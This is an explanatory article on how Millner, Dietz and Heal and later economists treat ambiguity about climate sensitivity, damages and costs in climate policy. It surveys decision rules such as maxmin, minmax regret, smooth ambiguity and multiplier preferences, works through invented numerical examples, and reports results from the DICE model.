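# Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal on ambiguity and climate policy

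## Why did Millner, Dietz and Heal think climate policy lacks agreed probabilities?

The economists Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal have studied how governments should judge climate policy when experts disagree about how likely its outcomes are. Economists normally attach a probability to each possible outcome of a policy and compare policies by their average results. In *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013) argued that scientists know too little about the climate to supply a single set of probabilities, and they tried out a decision rule that keeps the competing sets separate. In *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, Heal and Millner (2014) extended the argument to the economics of climate change, where they thought the probabilities were even less well founded.

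Both papers start from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. People face risk when they know the probabilities of the outcomes, as with a fair die, and ambiguity (also called deep or Knightian uncertainty) when the evidence doesn't justify any single set of probabilities.

### Savage's theory and Ellsberg's urns

Analysts usually evaluate decisions under risk by expected utility. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, multiply that number by the outcome's probability and add up the products; the best policy has the highest total. The version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive them from a person's preferences among acts, where an act fixes an outcome for every state of the world. In Heal and Millner's example, taking an umbrella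 means staying dry if it rains and carrying a useless umbrella if the sun shines. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as if she had one probability distribution over the states and maximised expected utility under it. This theory, subjective expected utility, covers even a person with no information, because it derives her probabilities from her choices and doesn't require evidence for them.

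The most important axiom here is the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two acts should ignore the states in which they give the same result. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, illustrate it with two bets on a horse race. Both give a trip to Rome if horse A loses, but if A wins, one gives a trip to Paris and the other a trip to London. Someone who prefers the Paris bet should still prefer it if Los Angeles replaces Rome in both, because the bets differ only when A wins. Heal and Millner concede that the principle is hard to argue with on its own.

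Daniel Ellsberg found a case in which many people reject it. His 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown proportion. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. A player wins $100 for drawing the colour she bet on. Ellsberg asked people informally how they would bet, and reported that they typically did not care which colour they backed within either urn. But most preferred betting on Urn II to betting on Urn I, whether the colour was red or black.

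No probabilities fit those answers. Preferring to bet on Urn II for both red and black implies that each colour is more likely there than in the other urn, but the chances of red and black must add up to one in each urn.

To apply the sure-thing principle, Ellsberg imagined pouring both urns into one and marking each ball with the number of its old urn. The player prefers betting on red-II to betting on red-I. Neither bet pays anything on black-II, so adding a $100 prize for black-II to both shouldn't change her preference, and she should prefer "red-II or black-II" to "red-I or black-II". She also prefers black-II to black-I, so if a prize for red-I is added to both of those bets, she should prefer "red-I or black-II" to "red-I or black-I". Together, these preferences imply that she would rather win on any ball marked II than on any ball marked I. But the urn holds 100 of each, so the odds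 are the same and she has no reason to prefer either bet.

Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion, and they still argue over whether it is a mistake. Savage himself recommended his theory only for "small worlds", in which a person can picture every contingency in advance. The climate hardly fits that description. Heal and Millner point out that scientists did not recognise until the 1990s that warming might disrupt the circulation of the Atlantic Ocean.

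### Twenty distributions for one number

Millner, Dietz and Heal used climate sensitivity, one of the most studied numbers in climate science, to show that climate policy involves ambiguity. Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average surface temperature from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Most integrated assessment models, which join a simple climate model to a model of the economy, need a value for it. The three economists plotted on one chart twenty published probability distributions that the climate scientist Malte Meinshausen and colleagues had collected in 2009. Under these distributions, a value below 1°C is very unlikely, and most have much of their weight between 2 and 4.5°C. Heal and Millner note that much of the disagreement concerns the chance of very high values, where the harm would be greatest.

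Millner, Dietz and Heal accepted the basic physics, calling it "unimpeachable" that carbon dioxide traps outgoing heat. They had doubts about the numbers derived from it, because the twenty studies used different climate models, statistical methods and data. Some studies used data from ancient climates, while others used the cooling after large volcanic eruptions or twentieth-century temperature records.

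The economists rejected both averaging the curves and picking the best one. The studies are not independent, since climate models share assumptions and modellers calibrate them on related data, so twenty curves provide less evidence than twenty independent studies would, and nobody can say how much less. Researchers cannot use the historical temperature record to rank the curves, because it had already been used to produce them. According to Heal and Millner, a decisive test would take an exact copy of the Earth, which scientists could expose to extra carbon dioxide to check each model's forecast. In their 2015 paper, they contrast climate modelling with election forecasting, where an analyst can average many roughly independent polls and weight each by its past accuracy.

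Anyone who averages the curves must therefore choose the weights largely by judgement, and here lies the central complaint. Write πₘ(S) for the probability density that study m gives to a sensitivity of S, and pₘ for the weight on that study. The average is

p₁π₁(S) + p₂π₂(S) + … + p₂₀π₂₀(S),

and an expected-utility calculation needs nothing more. Each πₘ comes from comparing a model with data, so it is objective on the condition that the model is right. The pₘ are largely guesses. After the multiplication and addition nobody can tell the two apart. Suppose that one study puts the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C at 5% and another puts it at 35%. Equal weights give 20%, and a policymaker who maximises expected utility will treat that figure exactly as she would treat 20% from a single well-tested model. Millner, Dietz and Heal thought she might reasonably want to treat them differently,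 and to favour policies whose expected results depend less on the guesses.

Evidence and guesswork are harder to separate than this suggests. Heal and Millner themselves say that many such studies combined experts' prior opinions with historical data, so the curves contain judgement too. Choosing twenty studies to plot also amounts to giving every other study a weight of zero. A weaker version of the complaint still holds, which is that the weights are based on much less evidence than the curves are, and the average hides this difference.

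### Betting on the climate

If knowledge of climate sensitivity is ambiguous, the ambiguity might show in how climate scientists bet. Millner, Calel and colleagues tested this with an online survey in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* (2013). They recruited by e-mail and word of mouth and kept 29 of 42 respondents, dropping people who did not know the literature on climate sensitivity or did not work mainly in climate science. Each scientist first gave the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of her own probability distribution for climate sensitivity. The 50th percentile, or median, is the value she thinks the true sensitivity is equally likely to be above or below.

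The scientist then chose between bets, each for $50. To test her median, she first chose between betting on red and betting on blue from an urn with 50 balls of each colour, then between betting that the sensitivity was above her median and betting that it was below. If she was indifferent both times, she chose between betting on red and betting on a sensitivity above her median. Someone whose beliefs are ordinary probabilities gives both a chance of one half and should be indifferent, so a strict preference for either violates Savage's theory. More complicated bets covered the other two percentiles. Ellsberg's urns came last, so that they wouldn't prompt anyone to think about ambiguity beforehand.

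Five of the 29 scientists (17%) violated the theory on at least one climate bet. Nine (31%) violated it on the urn bets, a low rate compared with the 80% found in some earlier studies of other groups. Three of those nine (33%) also violated it on the climate bets, compared with two of the other twenty (10%). Millner and colleagues took this difference as a sign that ambiguity, rather than carelessness, explained the climate choices.

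The statistical evidence for the link is weak. If there were no link, a gap this large would still appear about 8% of the time (P = 0.083, one-sided), and with so few people, a single different answer would have weakened the result considerably. The result is somewhat stronger for bets at the 95th percentile alone (P = 0.045), which fits the expectation that ambiguity is worst for high values. Although 24 of the 29 scientists bet as though they had ordinary probabilities, the experiment looked for ambiguity within each scientist's own beliefs. Scientists who each hold firm probabilities can still disagree with one another, and the twenty curves had suggested this kind of disagreement.

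### What scientists have done since

The twenty curves are now old. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least two in three and "very likely" to mean at least nine in ten. Its *AR6 WGI Headline Statements*, a summary of the same report, describe this range as narrower than the previous one. Researchers still use the 2021 likely range, and *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) opens with it.

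So scientists do now combine the evidence, which Millner, Dietz and Heal had said climate science could not do well. How much judgement this involves is a separate question. The IPCC assessed several lines of evidence separately, and drew only one-sided limits from the instrumental record and ancient climates. Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, describe the panel's framework as Bayesian, meaning that it updates probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), writing about a related quantity in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, criticise the panel for relying on expert opinion, for instance when it excluded some climate models as extreme and weighted the rest equally. The IPCC also graded its own limits, with high confidence in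 the lower limit of 2°C and only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5°C. Such grades describe the quality of a probability, and expected utility cannot take that information into account.

Jiang and colleagues offer the most direct challenge to the 2013 argument. They weighted 37 climate models by how well each matched observed temperatures from 2016 to 2024, and the combined forecasts were well calibrated on data not used in the fitting. But they estimated warming per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, which appears as emissions accumulate, whereas climate sensitivity takes centuries to show in full. Bauer and colleagues simulated what scientists could learn from measurements up to 2100. They found that scientists could estimate the short-term response to carbon dioxide precisely whatever its true value, but that a high climate sensitivity was much harder to learn. With a true sensitivity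 near 5°C, the central 90% of the estimates still spanned 2.9°C at the end of the century, compared with 1.16°C when the true value was low.

Weighting methods also give different answers. Jiang and colleagues cite one comparison in which Bayesian model averaging, their own technique, reduced uncertainty the most but was also the most sensitive to its input assumptions. Another method they cite gave a 95% confidence range of 3.18 to 3.44°C for climate sensitivity, far narrower than the IPCC's range. The weights depend on the standard used to judge the models. According to IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, another team favoured models that reproduce trends in the Earth's radiation and estimated the short-term response at 2.25°C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8°C. Drew Shindell of Duke University liked part of the method but was not convinced that radiation trends are a good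 way to judge models.

The 2013 position now looks too strong for the middle and lower end of the range. It holds up better for the upper end, which was always the main support for the case for ambiguity.

### Beyond climate sensitivity

Agreeing on probabilities is harder for climate forecasts than for climate sensitivity. Heal and Millner report that for temperature forecasts less than about twenty years ahead, the main sources of uncertainty are the exact present state of the chaotic climate system and the choice of climate model. From twenty to fifty years ahead, the main source is the choice of model. Beyond fifty years, it is future emissions, which depend on policies not yet chosen. Forecasts for one region, or for rainfall, are much less certain than forecasts of global temperature.

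Even with perfect climate science, we would not know how people will respond to rising seas or failing harvests. Economists have some statistical evidence on damages, mostly from agriculture, but most of the studies that Heal and Millner discuss relied on a single climate model. When Marshall Burke and colleagues reworked seven of them with a full range of climate models, the 95% confidence intervals became up to five times as wide. Technology is even harder to predict. Between 2002 and 2012, hydraulic fracturing pushed the American price of natural gas from $12 to under $4 per million British thermal units, and gas displaced coal, a change that would have been hard to imagine ten years earlier. No theory reliably forecasts long-run economic growth either.

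Heal and Millner distinguish this ignorance from disagreement about values. The discount rate, which sets how much a future benefit counts today, involves both. In the standard formula it equals δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption, δ is the discount on later people's welfare merely because they live later, and η measures aversion to inequality between generations. The value of g is an unknown fact, while people disagree about δ and η for ethical reasons that more data will not resolve. The economist Martin Weitzman had proposed treating his colleagues' recommended discount rates as estimates of one true rate. Heal and Millner object that the recommendations differ partly for ethical reasons, so society has to reconcile the differing views, perhaps by voting, rather than try to estimate a true rate.

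For the factual part, Heal and Millner gave three reasons in 2015 why economic models of climate change are harder to check than physical ones. First, the world had warmed only a little, so any effect on economic growth was hard to find in the records. This reason is now somewhat weaker, since human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, according to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), but that is still far below the 4 or 5°C at which the models differ most. Second, modellers assume much of what drives the economic models, which leaves no relationship to test. In DICE, William Nordhaus's integrated assessment model, they assume the paths of productivity, population and the cost of cutting emissions; in two others, PAGE and FUND, they assume the whole baseline path of world output. Third, an economic model that reproduced the last century well could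 still be wrong about the next, because models of growth and technical progress have only a patchy record of prediction, whereas physicists have confirmed the laws inside climate models in many other settings.

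## How do decision rules work when the probabilities are unknown?

A policymaker who refuses to average the twenty curves still has to choose a policy. Heal and Millner's 2014 review covers the decision rules she could use. Some use no probabilities, and others use many probability distributions without merging them into one.

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A government must choose between modest and deep cuts in emissions, and climate sensitivity is either low or high. Model 1 gives high sensitivity a probability of 0.1, and model 2 gives it 0.5. The government thinks the two models are equally likely to be right.

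| Policy | Utility if sensitivity is low | Utility if sensitivity is high | Expected utility, model 1 | Expected utility, model 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest cuts | 100 | 20 | 92 | 60 | 76 |
| Deep cuts | 80 | 60 | 78 | 70 | 74 |

Under model 2, for instance, modest cuts have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. Averaging the models gives high sensitivity a probability of 0.3, and modest cuts then have a higher expected utility than deep cuts, 76 compared with 74. Deep cuts are better if that probability is above one third, so the better policy differs between the two models.

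### Rules that use no probabilities

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the simplest rule, maxmin, in 1945. It selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 20 for modest cuts and 60 for deep cuts, so maxmin selects deep cuts. The rule needs only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst.

Woodward and Bishop applied maxmin to DICE in 1997. They compared two scenarios, a catastrophic one and Nordhaus's base case, and allowed the government to learn more and revise its policy in 2085. Heal and Millner report that the best policy under maxmin was to plan for the catastrophe and change course later if the base case turned out to be right. This policy would be best under maxmin however unlikely the catastrophe was, so the result depends heavily on which scenarios the analyst includes.

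Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz derived a more flexible rule, alpha-maxmin, from axioms for choice under complete ignorance. It scores each policy by

α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome),

where α, between 0 and 1, measures aversion to a lack of knowledge. Setting α = 1 gives maxmin, and α = 0 looks only at the best outcome. In the example, modest cuts score 100 − 80α and deep cuts 80 − 20α, so deep cuts win once α exceeds one third. This is the same threshold as for the probability of high sensitivity, because both policies do worst when sensitivity is high and α takes the place of that probability. The review says that alpha-maxmin needs only a ranking of outcomes. That holds at the two extremes, but any α in between requires numerical utilities, since a ranking cannot be averaged.

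Savage himself suggested another rule, minmax regret, for situations with little information. A policy's regret in a state is the utility of the best policy in that state minus its own utility. The rule selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If climate sensitivity is low, deep cuts yield 20 less utility than modest cuts, and if it is high, they yield 40 more. The maximum regret is therefore 20 for deep cuts and 40 for modest cuts, so the rule selects deep cuts.

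Heal and Millner consider minmax regret less conservative than maxmin, since it takes account of missed opportunities and not only the worst case. Awkwardly, adding an option that is not chosen can change which of the others wins. If the government could also do nothing, with a utility of 150 if sensitivity is low and −10 if it is high, the largest regrets would be 50 for modest cuts, 70 for deep cuts and 70 for doing nothing. Modest cuts would then win instead of deep cuts, although the utilities of both are unchanged.

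Economists have used maxmin and minmax regret in integrated assessment models. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, recommends them when a policymaker needs a single answer but has no probabilities for an uncertain parameter. Charles Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio applied minmax regret to six prominent climate models, assuming that one of the six was correct. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) objects that nothing justifies that assumption.

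Heal and Millner consider it an advantage that these rules need no probabilities when none are available, but a drawback when scientists know something about likelihoods, because the rules ignore that knowledge. They recommend the rules mainly for local studies, such as planning how one place should adapt, where climate forecasts are least informative. Applied to global policy, the rules lose more information. For example, they cannot use the fact that a climate sensitivity below 1°C is very unlikely, except by excluding such values altogether.

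### Rules that use many distributions

Truman Bewley's 1986 rule requires the fewest commitments. It ranks one policy above another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. In the example, modest cuts are better under model 1 (92 to 78) and deep cuts are better under model 2 (70 to 60), so the rule does not rank them.

Bewley gave up the axiom of completeness, which requires that people can compare any two options. He replaced it with an assumption of inertia, under which people keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution. The choice may then depend on which policy the government already has. Heal and Millner call this approach perhaps the most "honest" one when information is very poor, but say it too often fails to rank policies. If one policy were better than another under 999 of 1,000 plausible distributions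 but worse under the last, Bewley's rule would still not rank the two.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler kept completeness and gave up the sure-thing principle. Their 1989 rule, maxmin expected utility, scores a policy by its lowest expected utility across the set of distributions:

V(a) = the minimum, over all distributions π in the set C, of the expected utility of a under π.

Modest cuts score 60 and deep cuts score 70, both under model 2, so the rule favours deep cuts. Unlike plain maxmin, it uses the probabilities inside each model. If model 2 gave high sensitivity a probability of only 0.3, the rule would favour modest cuts by 76 to 74, while plain maxmin would still favour deep cuts.

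Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, explain how the axioms differ from Savage's. Gilboa and Schmeidler also drop his fourth axiom, which says that someone who would rather stake a prize on event A than on event B must do so whatever the prize. Savage used it to read off which event she thinks more likely. In place of the two axioms they put two others:

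- **Independence for constant acts.** If a person prefers f to g, she still does after both have been mixed in the same proportions with an option that gives the same outcome in every state. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version allowed mixing with any third option.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If a person is indifferent between f and g, she likes a mixture of the two at least as much as either.

Ellsberg's unknown urn shows why independence has to be restricted. Someone may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the urn. If she puts half her stake on each, she gets the same payment whichever ball she draws, which removes the ambiguity. Uncertainty aversion allows her to prefer this hedge to either bet, but full independence would require her to be indifferent between them. Mixing a bet with a constant payment provides no such hedge, so independence remains reasonable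 for those mixtures.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms, along with some more technical ones, chooses as though she had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Critics object that the axioms assume a dislike of uncertainty, while Savage's assume no particular attitude to it. Heal and Millner reply that everyone who applies Savage's theory to policy also assumes such a dislike when choosing a utility function.

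The set C comes from a person's preferences, just as Savage's single distribution does. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* that the theorem has no formal connection to any outside information about probabilities. An analyst who applies the theorem to climate policy by taking C to be the twenty published curves is therefore making an additional assumption.

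Heal and Millner object mainly that the rule is too cautious, because one implausible model can settle the matter. They prefer the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. It gives each model m a second-order weight pₘ, the decision maker's probability that the model is right, and scores a policy by

p₁Φ(EU₁) + p₂Φ(EU₂) + …,

where EUₘ is the policy's expected utility under model m. Φ is an increasing function, and its shape expresses the attitude to ambiguity. If Φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility with an averaged distribution. If Φ is concave, meaning that it flattens out as utility rises, a gain under one model doesn't make up for an equal loss under another, and a policy loses value when the models disagree about it.

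With Φ(x) = ln x, the average of ln 92 and ln 60 for modest cuts is 4.308. Converting this back gives 74.3, the expected utility that would be equally good if every model agreed on it. The figure for deep cuts is 73.9, so modest cuts still rank slightly higher. With the more concave function Φ(x) = −1/x, deep cuts rank higher, at 73.8 compared with 72.6 for modest cuts.

The rule separates beliefs from attitudes. The models and their weights describe what the decision maker believes. The utility function describes her attitude to risk within a model, and Φ describes her attitude to not knowing which model is right. An analyst can therefore vary the aversion to ambiguity without changing the beliefs. Maxmin expected utility does not allow this, since a large set C could reflect poor information or great caution. To get the separation, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji assumed that people choose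 among ordinary acts when the distribution is given, and also among "second-order acts", which are bets on which distribution is right. They assumed that expected utility governs each kind of choice, with its own utility function.

As Φ becomes more concave, the smooth rule approaches maxmin expected utility, because the worst model comes to dominate the sum. With Φ(x) = −1/x, model 2 contributes about 1.5 times as much as model 1 to the score of modest cuts. With Φ(x) = −1/x¹⁰, it contributes about 72 times as much, and the scores fall to 64.2 for modest cuts and 72.9 for deep cuts, closer to the maxmin values of 60 and 70.

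The smooth rule uses all the likelihood information, but it also needs second-order weights, which are largely guesswork. Heal and Millner accept this drawback because the rule keeps those weights separate from the models' own probabilities. The analyst must also choose Φ and the scale of utility together. Adding 100 to every utility in the example would change nothing under expected utility, but under the smooth rule with Φ(x) = −1/x it would switch the choice to modest cuts. Saying that a government has a certain degree of ambiguity aversion therefore means little until the utility scale is fixed.

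Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent designed the last rule in the review, multiplier preferences, for macroeconomists who have one favoured model and doubts about its details. The decision maker starts from a best-guess distribution q. She then considers every alternative distribution r, with a penalty for its distance from q:

V(a) = the minimum, over all r, of [expected utility of a under r + λR(r‖q)].

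R is the relative entropy, the sum over states of r(s) ln[r(s)/q(s)]. It is zero when r equals q and grows as they diverge. Because the rule takes a minimum, adding the penalty makes distant distributions matter less. A small λ means a small penalty and hence a greater fear that the best guess is wrong. The minimum has a simple formula:

V(a) = −λ ln[the average of e^(−u/λ) under q],

where u is the utility of the policy in each state.

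The example has no favoured model, so q is the averaged distribution, which gives high sensitivity a probability of 0.3. With λ = 100, the worst distribution for modest cuts raises that probability to about 0.49. Expected utility falls to 60.9 and the penalty adds 7.7, for a score of 68.7. The utility of deep cuts depends much less on climate sensitivity, and they score higher, at 73.6. With λ = 1000, the decision maker trusts q more, and modest cuts score higher, at 75.3 against 74.0. The choice switches at a λ of about 325.

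In 2012, Xepapadeas applied this approach to a pollutant, possibly a greenhouse gas, that economic output generates through an uncertain random process. He found what he called a "cost of robustness", meaning that a policy's expected payoff falls as the set of distributions it must cope with grows. In the two-policy example, a government that chooses deep cuts because it distrusts its best guess gives up 2 units of expected utility if that guess is right.

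Heal and Millner doubt that multiplier preferences suit climate change, where several quite different models are serious candidates. The rule ranks distributions only by their closeness to the best guess, so other evidence about how likely they are has no effect. Using the averaged distribution as the best guess also reintroduces the averaging that the other rules in this group were meant to avoid.

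### When every model may be wrong

Maxmin expected utility and the smooth rule both assume that one of the models is right. Economists have since tried to relax this assumption. Berger and Marinacci (2017), in *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics*, distinguish three layers of uncertainty. Risk is the randomness within a model, model ambiguity is not knowing which of the listed models is right, and misspecification is the possibility that none of them is.

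They illustrate the problem with damage functions, which relate warming to lost economic output. Other researchers had fitted three formulas to the same twenty estimates. At 2°C of warming, the formulas give losses of between 0.5% and 1% of world output. At 5°C, they give 7%, 14% and 31%. A government that considered only these three and didn't know which was right would face model ambiguity. But no theory clearly supports any of them, so all three could be badly wrong, a problem known as misspecification. Berger and Marinacci left misspecification out of their calculations, noting that it would magnify the difficulties.

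Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues supplied a rule that accounts for misspecification. They start from a set of "structured" models, which have some scientific basis, and surround each with "unstructured" ones, used only to test how a policy would fare if the structured model were wrong. In the version with relative entropy, the decision maker applies the multiplier formula to each structured model separately and judges a policy by its lowest result. With λ = 100, modest cuts score 88.4 under model 1 and 52.2 under model 2, while deep cuts score 77.8 and 69.5, so deep cuts win. They also win under maxmin expected utility, where the lowest scores are 60 for modest cuts and 70 for deep cuts. Accounting for misspecification therefore lowers the score of modest cuts by 7.8 and that of deep cuts by only 0.5.

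The theory behind this rule puts Bewley's idea to a new use by giving the decision maker two rankings. The first is incomplete and places one policy above another only if it is better under every structured model, after allowing for that model's possible errors. The second is complete because she eventually has to choose. An axiom called caution connects them by requiring her to take a sure option over an uncertain one unless the first ranking places the uncertain one higher. This leads her to judge each policy by the model under which it performs worst.

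Without caution, she can average the models' scores or apply a smooth function to them. This gives a rule with two separate settings: λ for the fear that each model is wrong, and ξ for aversion to ambiguity between models, through the function Φ(x) = −e^(−x/ξ). In both cases a smaller number means more aversion. The example shows that they can lead to different choices:

| Attitude | Modest cuts | Deep cuts |
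|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion only (ξ = 100) | 74.7 | 73.9 |
| Fear of misspecification only (λ = 100) | 70.3 | 73.7 |
| Both (ξ = λ = 100) | 68.7 | 73.6 |

The last row exactly matches the multiplier scores for the averaged distribution. Applying multiplier preferences to an average of models therefore means treating the two worries as equally strong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) likewise credits the 2025 theory with separating two attitudes that the earlier robust approach had combined.

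Misspecification also changes the meaning of the second-order weights. If every model is wrong, a weight cannot be the probability that a model is right, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reinterpret it as the probability that the model is the closest to the truth of those listed. This seems a more natural reading for climate models, which nobody believes are exactly right.

This protection does not cover outcomes that all the structured models rule out, because relative entropy puts an infinite penalty on any distribution that gives them weight. The rule can raise the probability of a disaster that some model includes, but it cannot add one that every model omits. Before the 1990s, the models would have omitted a disruption of the Atlantic circulation.

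## Does ambiguity aversion call for deeper emissions cuts?

In the two-policy example, the rules that penalise ambiguity mostly favoured deep cuts, because deep cuts did better under the more pessimistic model. With other numbers, the same rules could have favoured modest cuts. In their 2013 paper, Millner and colleagues worked out when ambiguity aversion raises or lowers the best level of abatement (cutting emissions below what they would otherwise be). They then used DICE to estimate how much this effect matters for climate policy.

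### When aversion raises abatement

Under the smooth ambiguity model, a government chooses the level of abatement, a, that maximises the weighted average of Φ(EUₘ). At the best level, the effects of a little more abatement under the different models cancel out:

p̂₁EU₁′(a) + p̂₂EU₂′(a) + … = 0.

Here EUₘ′(a) is the change in expected utility under model m from a small increase in abatement, and p̂ₘ is an "ambiguity-adjusted" weight:

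p̂ₘ = pₘΦ′(EUₘ) / [p₁Φ′(EU₁) + p₂Φ′(EU₂) + …].

Φ′ is the slope of Φ. For a government that is neutral towards ambiguity, the slope is constant and the adjusted weights equal the original ones. If Φ is concave, its slope is steeper where expected utility is low, so the pessimistic models count for more. The government's beliefs, the pₘ, stay the same, but it chooses as if the pessimistic models were more likely than it believes.

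Ambiguity aversion need not call for more abatement, since abatement may achieve little in the pessimistic models. Proposition 2 of the paper assumes that abatement has diminishing returns under every model. It shows that greater ambiguity aversion raises the best level of abatement if, at every level, extra abatement helps more in models with lower expected utility. Greater aversion lowers the best level if extra abatement always helps less in those models. In both cases, the government moves towards policies whose expected utility varies less across the models.

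The paper illustrates the proposition with two models. In one, the climate does not respond to emissions, so abatement is a pure cost. In the other it does respond, and abatement raises the chance that the damage will be mild instead of severe. The paper gives no numbers, but some invented ones show how the result works. Suppose that utility starts at 100, abatement costs 20a², severe damage costs 60 and mild damage 10, and the chance of mild damage is 2a − a², with a between 0 and 1. The expected utilities are then

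- 100 − 20a² if the climate is insensitive, and
- 40 + 100a − 70a² if it is sensitive.

With equal weights, an ambiguity-neutral government chooses an abatement level of a = 0.56, where a little more abatement lowers expected utility under the insensitive model as much as it raises it under the sensitive one. With Φ(x) = ln x, the adjusted weights at that level are 0.44 on the insensitive model and 0.56 on the sensitive one. The gain from more abatement then outweighs the loss, and the best level rises to 0.58. In the extreme case of maxmin expected utility, only the sensitive model counts and the best level is 0.71. The gap between the two expected utilities shrinks from 19.9 at the neutral choice to 14.1.

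Now suppose the government knows the climate is sensitive but doesn't know whether abatement costs 10a² or 50a². The expected utilities are 40 + 100a − 60a² and 40 + 100a − 100a². An ambiguity-neutral government chooses a = 0.63, one with a logarithmic Φ chooses 0.61, and an extremely ambiguity-averse one chooses 0.50. Ambiguity aversion reduces abatement here because it gives more weight to the pessimistic model, in which abatement is expensive.

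The proposition's condition is sufficient but not necessary. It rules out cases in which one model is more pessimistic at low abatement and another at high abatement. In those cases, ambiguity aversion may raise or lower abatement, depending on the exact functions. Millner, Dietz and Heal stated in the abstract of an earlier version, *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2010), that greater aversion could mean more or less abatement.

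Millner and colleagues argued that climate change resembles the example with the uncertain climate, not the one with uncertain costs, because of the size of the stakes. Ambiguity about climate science and damages matters most when governments abate little, while ambiguity about costs matters most when they abate a lot. The highest estimates at the time put the cost of holding carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million at about 10% of world output in present value. They thought this small compared with the lasting catastrophe that a climate sensitivity above 6°C would bring. This judgement about magnitudes does not follow from the proposition itself. In a newer model by Peixin Liu and colleagues, aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity or damages also increases abatement, while aversion to ambiguity about abatement costs reduces it, according to KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and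 optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025).

### Twenty distributions in DICE

To estimate the size of the effect, Millner and colleagues put the twenty published distributions for climate sensitivity into DICE, weighting them equally. They compared Nordhaus's published business-as-usual emissions path with one he designed to limit carbon dioxide to 560 parts per million, twice its pre-industrial level. For each path, they calculated the constant level of consumption per person that would be as good as the path itself. They measured the value of abatement as the percentage by which the 560 ppm path raised this level.

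Their Φ has a coefficient of ambiguity aversion, ξ, which is zero for a decision maker who is neutral toward ambiguity. Christian Gollier and Johannes Gierlinger had judged values between 5 and 10 plausible based on experiments on how people bet, and Millner and colleagues used 10 as their main case. They tried discounting later people's welfare at 0.1% a year, which Nicholas Stern and others defend on ethical grounds, and at Nordhaus's 1.5%.

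Millner, Dietz and Heal also had to decide how fast scientists would learn which distribution is right. Even a simplified treatment of this learning would have added 59 variables to the model, making it too large to solve, so they calculated results for two extreme cases, one in which the ambiguity disappears after a single 30-year step and one in which it never does.

The results depended mainly on the damage function. In DICE, damages rise roughly with the square of the temperature increase, reaching 1.7% of output at 2.5°C and 6.5% at 5°C. Martin Weitzman thought 6.5% was far too low, given that 5°C is more than the difference between today and the last ice age. His alternative matches DICE at 2.5°C but adds a term proportional to the temperature increase raised to the power 6.75. It gives losses of 9% at 4°C and 25% at 5°C, and Cai estimates that 6°C would mean losing half of output.

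With DICE's damage function, ambiguity aversion hardly changed the value of abatement. With Weitzman's damage function and discounting at 0.1%, the 560 ppm path was worth about 20% of consumption to an ambiguity-neutral decision maker and about 45% to one with ambiguity aversion of ξ = 10. Under Weitzman's function, ambiguity aversion mattered about as much as η, the parameter for aversion to risk and to inequality between generations, which economists have debated for much longer.

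A formula for the discount rate helps to explain the difference. Traeger, and separately Gollier and Gierlinger, had extended the standard formula, δ + ηg, to uncertain growth:

ρ = δ + ημ − (η²/2)(σ² + σ₀²) − ξ|1 − η²|σ₀²/2.

Here μ is expected growth in consumption, σ² is the variance of growth within a model, and σ₀² is the variance of average growth across models. The last term is the effect of ambiguity aversion. It lowers the discount rate, so future harm counts for more today, but only to the extent that the models disagree about growth.

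The last term is proportional to the square of that disagreement. Take η = 2, as in the main results, and ξ = 10. If the models' growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the term lowers the discount rate by 0.0015 points, which is negligible. If the standard deviation is one point, the term lowers the rate by 0.15 points, enough to raise the present value of a benefit 200 years away by about 35%. With DICE's damages, even a very high climate sensitivity hardly slows growth, so the models nearly agree about growth. With Weitzman's damages, their disagreement about high sensitivities leads them to disagree about how rich people will be. The formula assumes that growth is normally distributed, which isn't true in the simulations, and Millner and colleagues used it only to understand the pattern.

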